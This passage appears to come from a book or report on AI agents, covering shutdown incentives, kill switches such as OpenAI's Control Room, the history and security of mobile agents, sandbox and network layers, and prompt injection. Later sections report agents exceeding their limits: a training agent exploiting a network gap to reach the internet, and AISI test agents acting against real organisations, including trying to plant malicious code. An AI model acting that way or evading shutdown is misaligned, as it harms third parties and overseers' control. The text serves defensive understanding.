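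Another way to deal with the risk that an agent will resist shutdown is to avoid building agents with open-ended goals. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that engineers mostly build AI systems for particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a part, and that each system delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources. Drexler called these systems services. He argued that a large enough collection of them, including services that develop new services, could do everything people want from a general AI without any part of it pursuing long-term goals.

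A translation service could work this way. It may need to know a great deal about medicine, law and human relationships to translate well, but its work ends once it has produced the translation, so it has little to gain from staying switched on. On this view, the "short insignificant lives" that Bradshaw's group regretted are a safety feature, and people can still carry out long projects by combining many short services.

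The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against proposals of this kind in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that an AI that only advises has to wait for a person to act, so competitors whose AI acts directly will be faster and cheaper. High-frequency trading is the clearest example, since no person can approve trades that take less than a millisecond. Branwen also argued that agents learn faster because they can choose which data to gather and which experiments to run, instead of learning only from what they are given.

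The market of late 2026 mostly supports Branwen. Customers could have kept buying separate services for translation, scheduling and research, but four large companies still launched always-on agents that do all three. These products still follow Drexler's idea in part, because each run is short and many actions need a person's approval. But the series of runs has no natural end. An agent told to watch for a suitable apartment will keep watching after its user has signed a lease, unless someone tells it to stop or its instructions include a stopping condition.

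### What the companies require

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which is 37 pages long according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The draft would require autonomous work by Microsoft's own models to have an agreed end condition. Once a model reaches that condition, it may not continue or restart without new authorisation, according to Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026). Models also may not resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or make it harder for a person to pause, redirect or cancel a task.

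Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that companies and individuals can customise much of the models' behaviour but cannot switch off these requirements. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking a rule.

In the draft code, Microsoft accepts the trade-off that Drexler's critics predicted. According to Expansión, the company says it will build useful and safe systems even if that makes them less general, autonomous or capable. Microsoft has not yet trained any current model on the code, and it expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

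Microsoft has also begun working out how to test for the behaviour it wants. In one scenario, which InfoCom describes, someone stops a model partway through a file transfer. The model should stop without reversing the finished part on its own initiative. Reversing it would mean taking further actions after an order to take none, even though it might look helpful, and the person may have wanted to keep the files that had already moved. Stopping an agent therefore leaves someone to sort out half-finished work.

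A rule that a model learns in training works only if the training succeeds. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, a 10 October 2026 essay by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, addresses the possibility that it fails by advising companies to assume that a model is compromised and to contain it from the start. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that he compared this to an emergency brake, with which "an authorized person" could halt a model at any moment, even partway through its work.

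Nadella specified an *authorised* person, unlike the passer-by of 2001. According to Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*, the brake also has to work without the model recognising its own mistake. That avoids the off-switch game, because a model with no control over the switch can't act on an incentive to disable it. The incentive remains, so a capable model might still look for a way around the brake.

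OpenAI has built a brake of this kind, called Control Room, for its research. It announced the system on 9 November 2026, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. Every research job gets an identification number, which it must send whenever it asks a model for output. The software running the model checks with Control Room before answering. To stop a job, a person or an automatic monitor has Control Room mark its number as stopped. Models then no longer answer the job, though its own code may keep running.

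OpenAI put the check there because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, while all the jobs get their model output through a few central routes. The order therefore works even if a job's code is faulty. This is close to Carey's small, verifiable module, but it cuts off only the model, not everything the model has started. If the agent had already launched an ordinary program to copy files, that program might carry on copying.

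The halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a caching layer that handles the volume of requests, so a recent permission presumably stays valid for a short time. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. OpenAI chose to let one such failure stop every research job rather than let jobs run when nobody could stop them.

The switch itself may cause little of the delay in stopping an agent, as an episode in September shows. An agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to reach an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't. Staff were then unsure whether it should have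 stopped, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

OpenAI already had a rule that staff must halt a flagged process if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The September run continued for about five times that long.

If the monitor had triggered a working halt, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of the time saved would have come from not waiting for people to decide, so a switch that took five minutes would have saved nearly as much as one that takes 35 seconds. But when halts are automatic, every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. That is easier to accept for a training run, which researchers can restart, than for an agent in the middle of paying a company's staff.

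## Agents that move from machine to machine

An agent is easier to stop if its operator knows which machine it is running on. Many researchers in the 1990s still wanted agents that could move to wherever the data was and continue running there. Bradshaw's group complained in 2001 that practical restrictions kept such agents from going far. Mobile agents never came into wide use, but agents that stay on one machine have since become useful, which makes the failure of mobile agents a good test of the 2001 diagnosis.

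### Forms of mobile code

To do a job, a computer needs the data and a program that can process it in the same place. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, sort designs by what crosses the network to bring the two together:

| Design | What crosses the network | Where the work happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server | A request and a reply | The server | Looking up a bank balance |
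| Code on demand | A program, from server to client | The client | JavaScript in a web page |
| Remote evaluation | A program, from client to server | The server | A database query in SQL |
| Mobile agent | A running program and its data | Each host it visits | A Telescript agent |

With code on demand and remote evaluation, a program moves to another machine once and runs there. A mobile agent can move again at any point set in its own code, usually taking its intermediate results along.

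Mobile-agent systems also differ in how much of the running program they move. Strong mobility moves the code and the full execution state, so the agent resumes at its destination from the step it had reached. Weak mobility moves the code and usually some data, but the program restarts on arrival.

With weak mobility, the programmer has to write extra code to save the agent's place in its program before each move and restore it on arrival, just as standard Java required for surviving a crash. Strong mobility makes this code unnecessary.

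Telescript, which General Magic introduced in 1994, was the first commercial mobile-agent system and had strong mobility. After the instruction "go", the next line of the program ran on the new machine. IBM's Aglets used standard Java, so it had only weak mobility. *Mobile Agents* (Gray, Cybenko and colleagues, 2000) describes how an Aglets agent moves. The system lets the agent tidy up, stops it, and sends its code and data to the new machine. There the system runs a routine for arrivals and then starts the agent's main program from the beginning. NOMADS, which ran on the Aroma virtual machine, gave Java agents strong mobility, but only on hosts that had installed Aroma in place of standard Java.

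### One journey, step by step

D'Agents, a system from Dartmouth College, also had strong mobility. *D'Agents* (Gray, Cybenko and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent that travels to a server, searches the documents there and brings back the ones that match.

1. The agent's program reaches an instruction to jump to the document server. D'Agents pauses the agent and packs its code, its variables and its place in the program into a single block.
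2. The home machine signs the block, so that the receiver can check who sent it, and encrypts it for the journey.
3. On the document server, a program that waits for incoming agents decrypts the block and checks the signature. It can turn the agent away. If it accepts the agent, it decides what the agent may use, depending on who owns it.
4. The same program passes the block to an interpreter, the software that will execute the agent. Starting an interpreter takes time, so D'Agents keeps several running in advance.
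5. The interpreter restores the variables, and the agent continues with the instruction after the jump. When it has finished searching, it jumps home with the matching documents.

The block does not hold everything the agent was using. If the agent had a file open on its home machine, the system has to copy the file, keep a connection to it across the network, or leave the agent without it. Gray and colleagues say it is not always clear which resources should travel with an agent.

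Moving can also disrupt an agent's network links. D'Agents identifies an agent by its host's address and a number the host assigns. Both change with every jump, so a message sent to the old address doesn't reach the agent. Voyager, a commercial system, left a forwarder on the old machine to redirect messages, which works only as long as that machine stays online.

D'Agents sent all of an agent's code with it. Some other systems sent the data first and fetched pieces of code from the previous machine when the agent needed them. This made each move quicker, but it could strand an agent whose previous machine had gone offline.

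### The case for moving

In their 2000 paper, Gray and colleagues gave six reasons for letting agents move. An agent that works beside the data uses less of the network and often finishes sooner. It can react faster to events at its new location, and it can keep working while its owner's computer is disconnected. It can leave an overloaded machine for an idle one, and it can carry new functions to a machine whose owner never installed them.

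Their largest application combined several of these advantages. In late 1999, sixteen Dartmouth students carrying small computers with unreliable wireless links played soldiers who surrounded and seized a campus building. When a student reported a suspect, headquarters sent back photographs of possible matches along with the program for viewing them. Other agents searched databases of intercepted phone calls and news articles, and could keep working while the student who had sent them was out of contact.

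A chat server built on another system, Sumatra, kept moving to wherever the average delay to its users was lowest. In tests with realistic internet delays, its longest delay was a quarter to a half that of a server that stayed in one place.

### When does moving save traffic?

Moving an agent also uses network traffic. If carrying it to the data and back takes 400 kB, and each request it could have made from home takes 2 kB including the reply, moving saves traffic only if the job needs more than 200 requests. More generally, if the round trip takes *A* and each request with its reply takes *q*, moving saves traffic when the job needs more than *A*/*q* requests.

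The Dartmouth agents were much smaller than 400 kB. In the tests from 2000, an agent had about 1 kB of code and each exchange took about 2.3 kB, so moving the agent saved traffic after about two queries. Gray and colleagues estimated that an agent with twenty times as much code would have needed eight.

Saving time was harder, because the receiving machine had to set the agent up and then run it in Tcl, a slow programming language. The number of queries after which the moving agent finished first depended on the network and on how the agent reached the search program:

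| Speed of the network | How the agent reached the search program | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 1 Mbit/s | Any method | 6 or 7 |
| 10 Mbit/s | Called it directly | 15 |
| 10 Mbit/s | Through a direct connection to another agent | 45 |
| 10 Mbit/s | Through messages to another agent | Never faster in tests of up to 100 |

On the faster network, sending a message between two agents on the same machine took longer than sending an ordinary request across the network.

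The 2001 tests measured the effect of many people searching at once. Up to twenty computers each sent the document server a query every two seconds, and each query produced 60 candidate documents of 4.2 kB. A conventional client downloaded all 60, about 252 kB, and searched them itself. An agent took up 16.5 kB in each direction, plus 4.5 kB for each document it carried back. If 12 of the 60 documents matched, its round trip came to 87 kB.

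A conventional client that transfers 252 kB every two seconds uses about 1 Mbit/s, so ten of them should fill a 10 Mbit/s network. In the test, the conventional clients' query times jumped to more than two seconds when the tenth client joined, while the agents' query times stayed below two seconds even with twenty computers. On a 100 Mbit/s network, the conventional clients were faster than the agents.

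Sending an agent was therefore faster on slow or crowded links, at least in these tests. Gray and colleagues assumed that the server did not offer the exact search the client needed. They acknowledged that if it had, using that search remotely would always have been faster than sending an agent.

### More than one stop

An agent that visits several machines adds even more network traffic, because it has to carry everything it has collected so far. Suppose a 20 kB agent visits ten sites and collects 10 kB at each. Over eleven journeys, including the one home, the network carries 220 kB for the agent itself and 550 kB for the collected data, or 770 kB in total. With remote evaluation, the home machine would send a 20 kB program to each site and get 10 kB back from each, for a total of 300 kB.

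The agent generates less traffic if it can discard most of the data. Carzaniga and colleagues give the example of finding the busiest connection in a network. The agent keeps only the highest load so far, so its ten-stop tour generates about 220 kB of traffic, close to the 200 kB that remote evaluation would need. Only the first and last journeys, about 40 kB in total, involve the home machine, which helps when the network around that machine is congested. But the researchers found such cases rare, and none had led to a widely used application.

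Builders also found that agents seldom needed to make several stops. In *Mobile agent applications* (1999), Dag Johansen, who helped develop the Tacoma system, told Milojicic that his group had started with multi-stop agents as the default, but that single-trip agents dominated once the group built real applications. One of the most successful applications sent agents of 5 or 6 kB to filter terabytes of satellite images. Johansen counted these as mobile agents, but a program that makes one trip and returns a result needs only remote evaluation.

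### Vigna's ten reasons for failure

In *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet* (1999), Kotz and Gray predicted that nearly all major internet sites would accept some form of mobile code or mobile agents within a few years. In 2004, Giovanni Vigna's *Mobile Agents* gave ten reasons why mobile agents had not succeeded, drawn largely from personal experience of building and testing them. The reasons concern cost, engineering, infrastructure and security.

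Vigna says that mobile agents generally perform worse than remote evaluation or ordinary requests. The Dartmouth results support this only for fast networks. Kotz and Gray had expected most users to have connections of no more than about 1 Mbit/s, the speed at which agents did well. Connections have since become far faster, which removed much of the benefit.

Three of the reasons concern engineering. Mobile agents are hard to design because nobody can easily predict which components will meet and how they will affect each other. They are hard to write because they have to run in environments the programmer has never seen. They are also hard to test because an agent may visit its hosts in a different order each time. Carzaniga and colleagues add the problem of updating an agent that is already travelling, when nobody knows where it is.

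Two more reasons are that every host on an agent's route has to run software that can receive it, and that the agent and its hosts have to agree on what their data means. For example, an agent comparing prices has to know which of them include tax. There was plenty of software but no standard. A list from 2000 contained 72 mobile-agent systems, and most did little more than move a Java program from one machine to another.

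Site owners also had little reason to install any of these systems. Kotz and Gray saw that a site funded by advertising would lose money if agents read its pages instead of people. They acknowledged that no single application needed mobile agents badly enough to give everyone else a reason to support them.

The remaining four reasons concern security. When an agent arrives, the host has to decide whom to trust, but one person may have written the agent, another may have launched it, and a previous host may have changed it. Vigna also points out that worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, would spread easily through a network of machines that run travelling programs. The last two reasons are that a host can "brainwash" an agent by altering it and that an agent cannot keep secrets. Carzaniga and colleagues say security was arguably the main cause of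 the failure.

### Why a host can alter any agent it runs

A machine has to read every instruction in an agent's program to carry it out and every value to calculate with it, so whoever controls the machine can copy or change any of them. The machine's owner can pause the agent, save a copy, and run the copy repeatedly with different inputs to see what it does.

An agent can't protect itself by checking for interference, because the host also runs the check. If the agent is programmed to leave when its memory has been changed, the host can skip that instruction or make the check report no change.

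*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) describes how airline servers could tamper with an agent that books flights. The agent visits United Airlines, stores its fares, and moves on to American Airlines to compare them. American's server could raise the United fares in the agent's memory or make the agent skip to the part of its program that books with American. United's server could, before the agent leaves, change the number of seats it is to book from two to 100. If American is cheaper, the agent would then fill an American flight with false reservations, and real customers would have to fly with United.

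An attacker can even use a changed agent against its owner. In another of their examples, a security agent collects information from a suspicious machine and returns it to a trusted one. If the suspicious machine swaps the two addresses in the agent's memory and restarts it, the agent goes back to the trusted machine, collects information there and delivers it to the attacker.

If an agent's author digitally signs its code, any later host can detect a change to the code. The author can't sign the agent's future state in the same way, because the state is supposed to change as the agent works. In *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) say that there was no general way to detect malicious changes to an agent's state, and that it may be impossible to find out who made a change once the agent has visited several more hosts.

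The owner also cannot test whether a host ran the agent honestly by comparing the result with the right answer, because an owner who knew that answer would not have needed to send the agent.

### Why an agent cannot keep a key

Suppose the flight agent pays for the ticket by signing the order with its owner's private key, a secret number used to prove who signed. The agent has to calculate with the key to produce the signature, so the key has to be in the host's memory in readable form. Farmer and colleagues warn that someone will read it there.

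Encrypting the key doesn't help, because the agent would need a second key to unlock it, and the host could read that one too. If the owner gave the second key only to hosts that seemed trustworthy, those hosts could still use the first key as they liked, so the agent would be safe only if they were honest.

Farmer and colleagues recommended designing the task to avoid the problem. The agent should compare fares on a neutral machine, such as the customer's own, and then only make a reservation. The customer can pay separately from home, so the key never leaves the customer's control.

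An agent can safely carry a secret that it doesn't have to use on the way. For example, an agent that collects fares from United's server before moving to American's can encrypt them with its owner's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message but not to decrypt it. American's server then can't read the fares or change them in any useful way, but the agent can't compare them with American's fares until it returns to its owner's machine.

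### Encrypted functions and secure hardware

Sander and Tschudin (1998) showed in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* that software could let an agent secretly calculate polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication, on someone else's machine. Many people had believed that calculating in secret there required special hardware.

A simple case shows the idea. The furniture shop scores timber suppliers with the formula *aq* − *bp*, where *q* is quality and *p* is price, and it wants to keep the weights *a* and *b* secret. Some encryption methods let anyone add encrypted numbers together, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without unlocking them. Writing E(*x*) for the encrypted form of *x*, the agent carries E(*a*) and E(*b*) to a supplier. The supplier's computer puts in its own *q* and *p* and calculates

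*q* · E(*a*) − *p* · E(*b*) = E(*aq* − *bp*),

where the operations on the left are the special ones that work on encrypted numbers. If *a* is 5, *b* is 2, the quality is 8 and the price is 12, the result is an encrypted 16. The supplier learns neither the weights nor the score, and the shop decrypts the score when the agent returns.

But the agent cannot act on the score while it is away, because nothing on the supplier's computer can read it. If the agent revealed even whether the offer was good enough, the supplier could try different prices until it found the highest the shop would accept. The supplier can also lie about the quality, or delete the agent. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry found a way to extend this kind of calculation from polynomials to any program, but his method is much slower than ordinary computing and has the same weaknesses.

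Sander and Tschudin also described a way for an agent to sign its results without exposing the signing key. The method combines the key with the formula that produces the result, so a host can't use the key to sign anything else. Other researchers later built a working version. An agent could use such a method to sign only orders up to its owner's maximum price, although a dishonest seller could still charge that maximum.

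Secure hardware removes more of the problem. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, a paper from the late 1990s, proposed protecting visiting agents with a trusted hardware module in the host. If only the module can decrypt the agent, the host's owner cannot read the agent's key or change its memory, so the agent can compare fares and sign an order while it is away. Intel and AMD now sell processors with such protected areas, which can also prove to a distant user which program they are running.

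The agent's owner then has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the host, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors. Even a perfectly secure processor would depend on its host for power, network access and information about the outside world. An airline hosting the agent could still give it false fares or switch the machine off.

### What survived

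Supporters of mobile agents accepted that other methods could do any particular job just as well, but Gray and colleagues argued in 2000 that no competing technique offered all six advantages together. To match their document-searching agent without mobile code, the server's developer would have to add a special search. The application's developer would have to write an intermediary program, install it in several places, and use another tool to handle broken connections. A mobile agent could do all of this within one system.

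This is a good argument for a programmer with many different tasks, but site owners bore the risk of running strangers' programs on their machines, and they could usually satisfy their own users with something simpler. Huhns and Singh (1997), in *Mobile Agents*, had already argued that a server should offer a good language for requests. A request would specify the result, and the server would find it using its own optimised methods, keeping control of its memory and processor. They conceded that a very complex request language is hard to tell from a simple programming language.

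The simpler forms of mobile code survived. Looking back in 2007, Carzaniga and colleagues found code on demand everywhere, mostly as JavaScript in web pages. Remote evaluation was still used for older purposes, such as database queries and printing, and had spread to grid computing. But mobile agents had virtually no practical applications, and their main conference had last met in 2002. The researchers could not say whether poor technology had prevented applications or a lack of applications had held back the technology.

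JavaScript also runs on a host that its author cannot trust, since a visitor can read and change the code in a web page. A well-designed online shop therefore keeps its secrets and makes its final decisions on its own server. If a visitor changes a price in the page, the server still charges the real price. Farmer and colleagues recommended the same precaution for the flight agent.

### What moves today

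A language-model agent usually stays on one host and sends requests to other machines. When it needs to process a lot of data, the model often writes a short program or database query on the spot, and the harness sends it to run where the data is, a technique called remote evaluation.

Space in the context window matters more for these agents than network traffic, but the same calculation applies. At about four characters per token, all 60 documents in the D'Agents test would add about 63,000 tokens to the list of messages, while the 12 that matched would add fewer than 13,000. The harness sends that list again with every later call, so filtering the documents first would save about 50,000 tokens on each of those calls.

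Agents sometimes change machines, but their operators' software arranges the move. When AgentCore resumes a session on a new machine, the program restarts and uses stored records to continue from where it left off, which is a form of weak mobility. Suspending a whole virtual machine and restoring it elsewhere from a snapshot would be strong mobility, and would also carry over open files.

Weak mobility is much less limiting for agents built on language models. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the transcript holds most of the information about where an agent is in its task. A transcript of 110,000 tokens is about 440 kB of text, and the far larger model can stay where it is. Commands still running in the sandbox are harder to move, and the operator has to let them finish, restart them or copy the whole machine.

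A host can still be malicious, but the customer now knows who runs the host. A company that rents a hosted agent lets the provider's machines handle its transcripts, and relies on a contract and the provider's reputation. An agent that roamed among competing airlines would have had no such relationship with its hosts. Some data is still sealed. Claude's encrypted reasoning blocks, for example, work much like the fares that the flight agent sealed for the journey home.

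An agent that could choose its own next host would be harder to stop, as Franklin and Graesser feared in 1996. But a language-model agent that copied its harness to another machine would still need a model, and whoever runs the model could refuse its calls. This protection would fail if the agent could reach a machine powerful enough to run a model that anyone can download.

Today's agents do much of what mobile agents were meant to do, but without moving between machines. Johansen's group sent a small agent from a mobile phone to a weather server, where it waited for a chosen condition and then phoned the user. An always-on assistant can do the same from a data centre while its user's phone is switched off, by checking a weather service or receiving its alerts. Bradshaw's group was right that agents could not move freely, but most of the work people wanted from them did not require them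 to move.

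## The boundaries around today's agents

Since today's agents stay on one machine and send requests to other machines, people can control them by controlling those requests. A request usually passes through several layers of software before it has any effect, and each layer can stop it. Bradshaw's group complained about the restrictions on agents, but the owners and operators of language-model agents set most of the restrictions, and the websites the agents visit set the rest.

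### Booking a ticket

Suppose the furniture shop's owner asks an agent to book a train to a trade fair on Friday, for no more than $150.

1. **Tool permissions.** The model outputs a call to the browser tool, with the address of the railway's website. The harness compares the call with its rules, which might allow browsing, forbid deleting files and require the owner's consent for a purchase. If a rule forbids the call, the harness returns an error to the model and runs nothing.
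2. **The sandbox.** The browser runs in a container or virtual machine that holds a working folder and little else. It can save the ticket in that folder. If it tries to open the shop's accounts, the operating system blocks the attempt.
3. **The network list.** The request leaves through a proxy, a program that passes on traffic after comparing each address with a list. The railway is on the list. If the company that processes the railway's card payments isn't, the booking fails on the last page, though nobody meant to prevent it.
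4. **Credentials.** The agent has to log in to the owner's railway account and pay. A careful developer keeps the password in a store outside the sandbox, which adds it to the request on the way out, so the password never enters the context window. The card can have a limit of its own. If the agent chooses a $400 fare, the bank declines the payment.
5. **The site's rules.** The railway's server receives the request and applies the railway's terms. The railway may accept the booking, slow down a visitor that sends too many requests, or turn software away altogether.

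The owner's instruction to spend no more than $150 is text in the context window. It isn't one of these layers, because the model will usually follow it but can misread or overlook it. The card's limit still applies if the model gets the price wrong.

A developer also has to know which machine a tool runs on, because the sandbox gives no protection from a command that runs outside it. In Zhang and Jiang's program, each request should name the machine that will run the agent's commands. If it doesn't, the commands run on the central machine, even if the rest of the session ran elsewhere. Zhang and Jiang call this a hazard for anyone writing software to work with theirs, and they admit that the program still has no enforceable way to decide which tools an agent may use.

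### What an agent may do, and how much of it

Access control determines whether a program may do something, such as write to a particular folder, while resource control limits how much it may do and how fast. The stock agent that ordered bearings by the crate would have passed every access check, because ordering bearings was its job, so only a limit on quantity or spending would have stopped it.

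Java at first controlled only what programs could access. In 1996, web pages could contain small Java programs called applets, which browsers ran in a sandbox. An applet could not read or change the visitor's files and could connect only to the server it came from, while a Java program installed on the computer could do anything its user could. Java 2, released in 1998, replaced these two fixed levels of access with a policy file, in which an administrator could give different permissions to code from different sources. One company's program might be allowed to read only one folder and contact only one address.

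When a program tried to open a file, Java 2 checked every function in the chain of calls that led to the attempt. It allowed the attempt only if they all had permission, unless a trusted function had explicitly vouched for its callers. Untrusted code therefore could not normally reach a forbidden file by calling trusted code that had access to it.

An applet could still keep the processor busy forever. By 2001, Aroma could prevent this by counting the instructions it ran for a program and slowing the program down. An administrator could limit the program's share of the processor and the speed and total amount of its disk and network use. Bradshaw's group therefore wanted agents to run within boundaries. A site owner who can limit a visiting program to a tenth of the processor has less reason to refuse it.

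Most of these controls have modern equivalents outside Java:

| What someone wants to limit | Around 2001 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Files a program can open | Java 2's policy file | Linux namespaces, which give each container its own view of the machine |
| Addresses it can contact | Java 2's policy file | A proxy with a list of addresses |
| Processor time | Aroma | Linux control groups |
| Disk and network use | Aroma | Control groups, disk quotas and traffic limits |
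| Money and model calls | Rarely relevant | Card limits and token budgets |

Java's developers permanently disabled its permission system in 2025. Few programs still used it, and it was expensive to maintain.

Resource limits often allow a short burst of activity followed by a steady rate. If an agent can spend *B* dollars at once and its allowance then refills at *r* dollars an hour, the most it can spend in *t* hours is

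*B* + *rt*.

If a stock agent has a $500 spending allowance that refills at $100 an hour, it can spend at most $1,100 when it goes wrong and a manager notices six hours later. Without that limit, it could spend any amount in those six hours. The manager also needs an off switch, because even slow spending would eventually add up to a large loss.

### Text written by strangers

To book the ticket, the agent reads the railway's pages and perhaps some reviews of hotels near the fair. The harness puts this text into the same list as the owner's request. A malicious reviewer could include a sentence telling agents to forward their users' email, which is called prompt injection. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines prompt injections as hidden instructions designed to manipulate AI coding assistants, but they can target any agent that reads strangers'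 text.

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing its authority. Java 2's check on the chain of functions was a defence against this. Nothing similar exists for a language model, because the harness can detect the model's request to send an email but can't determine whether the owner's words or a stranger's led to it. Developers train models to treat instructions in web pages as information rather than orders, which makes attacks fail more often but doesn't rule them out.

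Even a very low success rate matters for an agent that reads all day. Suppose an agent reads 200 pages a day, and one page in 100,000 contains an instruction that works on it. In a year it reads 73,000 pages, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^73,000 ≈ 52%.

If the model were ten times harder to fool, the chance would fall to 7%, which is still high for a product with a million users.

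The harm an attack can do depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that reads only public pages may give its user a wrong answer. If it can also read the user's email but can't send anything out, the private information stays where it is. But if the agent can read strangers' text, read private information and send messages, an attacker may be able to steal that information. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft. For the train booking, the network list provides most of this protection, because it lets the agent contact the railway but not an address that a reviewer made up.

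### Two agents that went too far

Agents can also misuse their access when nobody has attacked them. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but one of the project's maintainers refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

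None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. The sandbox kept them away from AISI's other systems, as intended, but it wasn't designed to protect anyone on the internet. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for internet access and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

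The AISI test provides little evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The public versions of these models have their misuse filters on, and AISI couldn't establish how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. But agents also went beyond what was permitted in other runs, where they had everything they needed.

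In OpenAI's case, a model in training accidentally gained limited internet access on 20 September. Staff took more than two hours to stop the run by hand, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, frontier models now train without live internet access and run in sandboxes with restricted permissions, inside virtual machines and behind further network boundaries.

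Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three more accidents, in which another company's badly configured test environment let Claude models reach the internet and gain unauthorised access to real computer systems. Such cases are a good reason to use several layers. If three layers each failed independently once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together once in a million. But one faulty service can weaken several layers at once. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that after an earlier incident, in July, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and changed its network so that a break-in at one point would not automatically give wider access.

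### Websites that refuse or charge agents

The shop's owner can loosen the first four layers but not the railway's rules. Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The file is only a request, so owners who want to enforce it have to make their servers refuse those visitors.

A site can also charge automated visitors. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, a service for programs that gather pages for AI companies. When one of these programs requests a page, the site replies with a standard "payment required" code and a price. The program can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. A shop would seem to have less reason to charge a shopping agent or turn it away, because the agent already brings a sale.

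Amazon has still turned such agents away. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, Meta's always-on agent, from its store, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and collects data from their accounts. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show customers products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Meta had already said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment details, because it uses them from secure storage.

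Amazon's longer dispute is with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought the assistant probably needed Amazon's permission, even if its users had given theirs.

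The appeals court reversed that order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that an important question was whether an agent's actions count as access by the company that developed it. When a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes this description from the ruling and summarises the court's view that Perplexity's users, rather than the company, access Amazon. Perplexity therefore probably did not break the law.

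Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. In the latest decision, on 1 December, the judge removed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). In May, the judge had set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026).

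Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity's position makes the agent seem more like a friend the customer sends to pick up a meal, who wouldn't normally need the restaurant's approval. An agent acts on one customer's instructions, as a friend would, but one company runs it for many customers, as with a delivery app, and can change how it behaves for all of them.

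The companies also have money at stake. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, Perplexity argued that Amazon really wanted to keep advertising to shoppers, a motive that Kotz and Gray had foreseen in 1999. Amazon also has its own agent. CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports that in November, less than two months after blocking Muse, Amazon began letting some customers shop with its assistant by text message. The block protects Amazon from a competitor, though its complaints about security may still be sincere.

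The August ruling only removed a court order against one agent. It didn't require Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon blocked Muse without a court order. For now, whether an agent can use a large shop depends mainly on what the shop can detect and on what the shop and the agent's company agree to.

### How an agent can prove who sent it

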